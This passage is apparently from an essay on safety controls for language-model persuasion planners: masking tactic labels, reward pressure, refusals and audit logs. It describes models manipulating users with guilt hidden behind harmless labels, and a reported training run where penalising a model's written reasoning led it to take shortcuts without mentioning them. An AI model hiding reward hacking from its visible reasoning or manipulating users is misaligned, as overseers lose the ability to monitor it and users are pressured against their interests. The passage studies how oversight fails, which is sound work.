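A mask doesn't change what the reward favours. In the charity example, forbidding shaming raised the probability of an emotion appeal from 0.2 to 0.4. Suppose the language model uses guilt in 30% of its emotion appeals. Before the mask, 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 56% of messages contain shaming or guilt. After the mask, 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% do. This is a big improvement, but someone who saw no shaming in the strategy log might assume that the problem had disappeared.

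If guilt works well on the simulated donors, further training may lead the planner to use emotion appeals in 90% of turns, which would bring guilt back up to 27% of turns. The developer could forbid emotion appeals too, but would lose the honest ones. The language model could also put guilt into a credibility appeal, for example by mentioning how many neighbours have already given.

Masking the three inappropriate tactics in Huang and colleagues' sofa negotiation would not have blocked the buyer's unsupported sales claim, which was labeled "Inform". The planner could have replaced the final threat with "Counter", and the language model could still have written the same ultimatum. No published study seems to have measured how much manipulation remains in the messages after a developer masks the obvious labels.

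### Penalties on written reasoning

Penalising the visible record of a tactic can also make the record less honest. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

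A planner that writes free-form advice, such as the EPO strategist, is the closest parallel among dialogue planners. It could avoid a penalty on certain phrases by rewording them.

A planner with a fixed set of labels has less room to do this. Gemini could take a shortcut without writing about it. A planner that sends only labels must choose one at every turn, and that label is the instruction the language model receives, so the planner has no other way to influence the message. If the mask forbids shaming, the planner can't send the language model a hidden instruction to shame someone.

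Restricting a planner's strategies doesn't work for vectors that nobody can interpret, and it works for labels only while they keep their meaning. With a frozen language model and a fixed table of instructions, "emotion appeal" leads to much the same kinds of messages after the planner is trained as before. If the language model is also trained on the reward, "emotion appeal" can gradually come to produce messages that appeal to guilt.

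### Refusals by the language model

The language model may refuse an unethical instruction, which gives the user a second layer of protection. Refusals can stop a careless operator, but an operator who controls the prompt can weaken them, as Huang and colleagues did for their experiment.

Nozue and colleagues rely on the model's safety training as their first safeguard, but they also cite *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, which found that most language models use manipulative tactics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results in that study suggest that a model that is strict about which tasks it accepts can be much less strict about how it carries them out.

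Refusals and masks also tend to catch the same cases. Imagine 100 manipulative messages, 60 produced by explicit instructions such as "shame the donor" and 40 by harmless labels such as "Inform". A mask on the explicit acts stops the first 60. Suppose the language model's refusals stop 80% of the explicit cases and 5% of the others. Alone, refusals would stop 48 + 2 = 50 messages, but adding them to the mask stops only 2 more, for a total of 62. The other 38 still reach the user because they come from harmless labels, which the mask allows and the model rarely refuses.

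Refusals matter more when there is no mask, or when the operator removes it.

### Who controls the list

Operators can add acts to the list as easily as they can delete them. Nozue and colleagues added time pressure and scarcity by editing a prompt, and they note that developers could use the same 31 strategies with reinforcement learning. A company could forbid shaming during a product's safety review and allow it a month later. With a planner like PADPP, it could also change the weights without changing the list.

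An auditor needs a record of the action set, the mask and the weights at each turn, as well as the chosen act. If shaming never appears in the log, the mask may have blocked it every time, or the planner may have been allowed to use it but not yet selected it. In the second case, the planner could still shame the next user.
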